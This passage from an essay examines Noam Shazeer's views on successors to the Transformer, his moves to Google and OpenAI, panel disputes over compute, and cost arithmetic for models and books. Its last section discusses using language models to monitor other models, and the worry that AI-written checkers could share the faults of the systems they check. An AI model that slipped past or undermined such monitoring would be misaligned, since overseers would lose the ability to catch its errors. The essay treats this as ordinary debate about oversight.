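Shazeer also did not treat the Transformer as the final design. Patel asked him to suppose that researchers had a 10 percent chance each year of a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, and that AI made the research community a thousand times larger. He asked whether breakthroughs would then come every year or every day. "Maybe," Shazeer answered. "Sounds potentially good." Shazeer had just said that even a brilliant researcher's seemingly certain idea has about a 2 percent chance of working, so one should try a hundred, a thousand or a million ideas. With 100 independent ideas at those odds, the chance that at least one works is about 87 percent. His argument is about how to find a better design and does not specify one.

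Shazeer doesn't name a successor in his August 2025 Hot Chips slides either. Under the heading "What LLMs Want", he lists computation, parameters, depth and the flow of information through a model, along with "Nonlinearities?", and suggests that the gains from each may be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling brings the same improvement. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Do LLMs Want from Hardware* sums up the talk as "more, more, more of everything". A Transformer can use more of all of these, as could many other designs.

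### Google, then OpenAI

Shazeer had changed jobs by the time he spoke to Patel. On 2 August 2024, less than five months after the panel, Character.AI announced that it had licensed its language model technology to Google and that Shazeer and De Freitas would return there (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, Reuters). Fortune (2026) put the deal at $2.7 billion. Google made Shazeer a technical lead of Gemini, its main family of models, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to Moyo (2026) in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*.

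He stayed less than two years, announcing on 17 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, also for Reuters, called the move a surprise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company's beginning: "Only took 10 years." Huxiu reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Shazeer would lead architecture research.

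At OpenAI, Shazeer will work both on new architectures and on developing the existing Transformer further, according to 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that draws on reporting by The Information. Huxiu's article opens with only the first of these tasks, saying that the Transformer's founder has joined the search for what comes after it. A second commentary, Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), lists the freedom to explore new designs among his main wishes, but doesn't quote him saying so. Shazeer mentioned neither the Transformer nor a successor in his own announcement, which Moyo quotes. He called leaving "a difficult decision", praised his colleagues at Google and said he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team.

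## Whether AI models use too much computation or too little

The question of a successor to the Transformer led the panel to argue about how much computation models use. In BlockTempo's transcript, Jones ends his reply to Gomez by saying that Huang may not like the answer, but models use too much computation and developers waste a lot of it. Huang replies that Nvidia is making it all more efficient. The complaint about computation follows so abruptly from Jones's point about the industry that another speaker may have made it. Gomez made a similar complaint to VentureBeat.

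Uszkoreit answered that the total amount of computation mattered less than how a model distributes it. NVIDIA quotes him as saying it was about "spending the right amount of effort and ultimately energy on a given problem". Polosukhin then gave 2 plus 2 as an example and called for adaptive computation. Shazeer later said that models were too cheap and still too small.

Uszkoreit and Shazeer could both be right, since a model can be too large for one question and too small for another. Jones and Shazeer disagree more directly, but considering the costs of training and running a model separately resolves some of their disagreement. A developer pays once to train a model, then pays to run it for every token.

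### Two plus two

A plain language model does about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with a trillion parameters does about 2 trillion operations per token. Reading "2 + 2 =" and writing "4" takes about five tokens, so the model does about 10 trillion operations for a sum that a calculator does in one. At the price per operation that Shazeer used on the panel, those operations cost only a thousandth of a cent, and a billion such questions a day would cost $10,000 a day. Using a model a hundred times larger than necessary for a long, easy job, such as sorting all of a company's emails, wastes far more.

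Huang said that an AI should use a calculator for 2 plus 2, because that takes the least energy. Shazeer agreed, and said that the systems his fellow panelists were building were clever enough to do so on their own. To use a calculator, a model usually writes a request such as "17 × 24" in a set format. A program outside the model does the multiplication and adds 408 to the text, and the model continues from there. This makes hard arithmetic reliable, but it doesn't save computation on easy problems, because the model has to read the question and write a request of several tokens before the calculator runs, while "4" is a single token.

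To save computation, a smaller component has to process the question before the large model does. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Patel, Dean imagined a router that sends an easy maths problem to a tiny model and a hard one to a big model. He also described a method already in use, in which a small model drafts four tokens and the large model checks them together. If the first three are right, the large model advances three tokens but reads its parameters from memory only once. The large model still does the arithmetic for every token, so the method saves time on the chip rather than operations.

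Shazeer's Hot Chips slides list speculative decoding and multiquery attention among the things he has worked on since 2018. Multiquery attention reduces the memory a model needs for each token by letting all the attention heads share some of the stored numbers. So he has put a lot of work into making models cheaper to run, and he complained on the panel that developers weren't using the savings to make better models.

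### Shazeer's sum

Shazeer supported his view with a calculation, which the transcript garbles at one point. It gives the cost of a single operation as "10 to 18 dollars". At $10 an operation, one token from his example model would cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year. He must have said "10 to the minus 18", and the minus sign got lost on the way into Chinese. With it restored, the sum works:

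- 500 billion parameters × 2 operations = 10¹² operations per token
- 10¹² operations × 1 million tokens = 10¹⁸ operations
- 10¹⁸ operations × $10⁻¹⁸ = $1

The transcript correctly gives a trillion operations per token and a dollar per million tokens, so the price per operation must be $10⁻¹⁸. Shazeer also gave that price in English eleven months later, when he repeated the calculation to Patel, including the comparison with a paperback.

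His slides allow a rough check of the price. Renting the Google chip in his 2018 example cost about $4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per operation, and a fourfold fall by 2024 is easy to believe. But the figure holds only if the chip is always busy, which is harder to arrange when a model writes one token at a time.

Shazeer told Patel that a dollar spent on a paperback buys about 10,000 tokens. That is about right for a novel of 75,000 words, which has around 100,000 tokens and might cost $10. A dollar buys a million tokens from the model, so the book costs 100 times as much per token. The ratio varies by book. *War and Peace* has perhaps 750,000 tokens, and at $15 it would cost only about 20 times as much per token as the model.

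A bigger problem is that Shazeer compared the shop price of a book with the cost of the arithmetic alone. The book's price covers the author, the printer and the shop, but his figure of $1 per million tokens leaves out training, staff, idle chips and profit. At the time of the panel, OpenAI charged $30 for a million tokens written by GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic charged $75 for Claude 3 Opus. By his figures, a million tokens of paperback cost $100, so customers of the best models were paying 30% to 75% of the price of a paperback, rather than the 1% his comparison implied.

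With Patel, Shazeer extended the comparison to people. He said using a model was 10,000 times cheaper than talking to a customer support agent and at least a million times cheaper than hiring a software engineer. These ratios imply that a dollar buys 100 tokens from the agent and one from the engineer. An agent paid $20 an hour would then produce 2,000 tokens an hour, and an engineer paid $100 an hour would produce 100, or about ten lines of code, both of which are plausible. He seems to have made the same point on the panel with medicine, saying that the applications were worth a million times more than the computation. In the transcript he calls them more valuable than curing cancer, but he more likely gave curing cancer as an example.

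### Why a low price is not enough

Shazeer's argument that models should use more computation because it is cheap also needs the premise that the extra computation improves the answer by more than it costs. He didn't defend this premise on the panel, at least in the transcript.

He has since suggested in his Hot Chips slides, with a question mark, that the gains from computation are logarithmic. He also told Patel that each doubling of spending might make an assistant 5 or 10 IQ points smarter, and asked whether people would rather pay $10 a day for an assistant or $20 for a smarter one.

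Suppose an answer costs a tenth of a cent, and each doubling of the computation makes it worth 10 cents more to the user. The first doubling costs another tenth of a cent, the second two tenths, and the seventh 6.4 cents. The eighth would cost 12.8 cents, so the user should stop after seven, with 128 times the original computation. If each doubling is worth only 0.15 cents, the user should stop after one. Shazeer's case for more computation therefore holds for a question that a lawyer might charge $200 to answer, but mostly fails for a pancake recipe. This conclusion is close to Uszkoreit's position.

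How a developer uses the extra computation also matters. On the panel, Shazeer wanted larger models, but when talking with Patel he put more weight on letting a model "think harder" by writing out more reasoning before it answers. He predicted "an explosion" from this. A larger model uses more computation on every question, including 2 plus 2, while a developer can reserve longer reasoning for hard questions.

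The larger model also costs far more to train. In his slides, Shazeer counts six operations per parameter per training token. Training his 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or $30 million at his price. A model a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times as much text, would take 10,000 times as many operations and cost $300 billion. Running it would cost $100 per million tokens, the same price per token as a paperback. Such a model looks affordable compared with books, but no company could have paid to train it in 2024, even with enough text.

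### Longer reasoning and higher prices

The labs turned to longer reasoning within months of the panel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. After October 2024, every model that set a new high on this scale was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 2.16 at its highest setting, slightly above GPT-4.5 (2.09), OpenAI's largest chat model when it came out in February 2025. This favours what Shazeer told Patel over what he said on the panel. However, the tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where working through a problem helps most.

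Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the top score began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, a month after the panel. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, connects this with reasoning models and with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewarded for good answers. The timing doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI didn't release o1, the first well-known reasoning model, until that September. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in their data, but their method also detected a break 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

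Polosukhin got much of what he asked for. Many models now have a setting for how long they reason, like the "dial" that Dean described to Patel. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so a 200-token reply cost half a cent and a hard problem with 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost 50 cents. But the computation for each token stays about the same, so a reasoning model adapts by writing more, not by using fewer parameters for the easy parts.

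The Opus price was a third of what Anthropic had charged for Claude 3 Opus, so for a while leading models became both better and cheaper, the opposite of what Shazeer wanted. Then the prices of top models rose again. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times more, and takes this as some evidence that the model is about five times larger. If the comparison is with Opus, a million tokens from Mythos cost about $125, more than the price of a paperback. Some customers pay this, which is good evidence for Shazeer's missing premise, at least for valuable work.

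Most models don't seem to have grown so much. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token, close to the 500 billion in Shazeer's example. Nesov based this partly on prices and assumed profit margins, and had earlier guessed 650 billion, so the estimate is uncertain.

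### Cheaper training

The evidence on training supports Jones more. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of training computation, and each doubling of computation added about 0.12 points on the capability scale. The best models overall improved each year by about 0.3 points more than their extra computation could explain. Gaining 0.3 points from computation alone would take about six times as much, so they concluded that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year.

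At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million a year later and $3 million the year after. Most of the computation in a training run would then be avoidable, though nobody knew how at the time. The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the family, it ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, and each family had only four models. The method also assumes that gains are logarithmic, so it can't resolve the point marked with a question mark on Shazeer's slide.

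In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". At Shazeer's price, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress, but the company has not published how much each one contributed.

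Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $100 million training run is about 1 percent of that quarter's spending. Even if idle chips tripled the run's real cost, nearly all the money would go to other training, experiments and running models for customers. Jones can point to the falling cost of a given capability, but Shazeer can point out that companies keep buying more computation anyway.

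### Character.AI and the host

When Huang asked the authors why they had started their companies, Shazeer said that in 2021 the technology was already excellent but wasn't benefiting many people, and that the ultimate goal was to help people all over the world. He admitted that many users had come for entertainment at first. This probably explains his comparison with a paperback, since Character.AI offered a pastime and a novel is a cheap one. But it is hard to reconcile with his wish for more expensive models, because a company whose users mostly chat for fun has to keep the cost of each chat low. Gomez said that his motive was similar, and that he wanted to make the technology more economical.

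Shazeer's call for bigger models suited Huang, whose company sold the chips. Nvidia's AI-related sales had risen more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Shazeer probably meant it, though, because he made the same case to Patel while working at Google, which designs its own chips.

Shazeer repeated the argument at Hot Chips. His slides list the hardware properties that benefit language models, starting with operations per dollar, followed by memory, faster access to it and faster networks. A slide placed after his 2018 plea for supercomputers reads "I Told You So". ServeTheHome remarked that this message was probably good for Google, which is fair because Google also rents out computation.

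### What he said about risk

The Tencent transcript records no remark by Shazeer on safety, risk or regulation, but Huang didn't ask about them, so his silence is weak evidence of his views. In 2025, Patel asked him whether AI that improves AI might soon lead to a very rapid rise in capability, and Shazeer said he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. When Patel suggested that a mistake during such a rise might be impossible to fix, Shazeer answered that as systems become more powerful, "you have to be more and more careful."

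Shazeer's main proposal was to use language models to check the output of language models. He argued that analysing text seems easier than generating it, and expected this to solve many of the problems of control. He added that Google had a business reason to get control right, since safety often limits what it can release. Patel objected that AI systems would eventually write much of the code for the checkers as well. Dean replied that people should decide which changes go into a system, and Shazeer repeated that recognising something is easier than producing it. That may be true of an honest mistake, but it doesn't answer Patel's worry that the checker might have the same fault as the model it checks.

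Shazeer also said that developers should mostly let people do what they want with AI systems, but he opposed using one to create a million evil software engineers.
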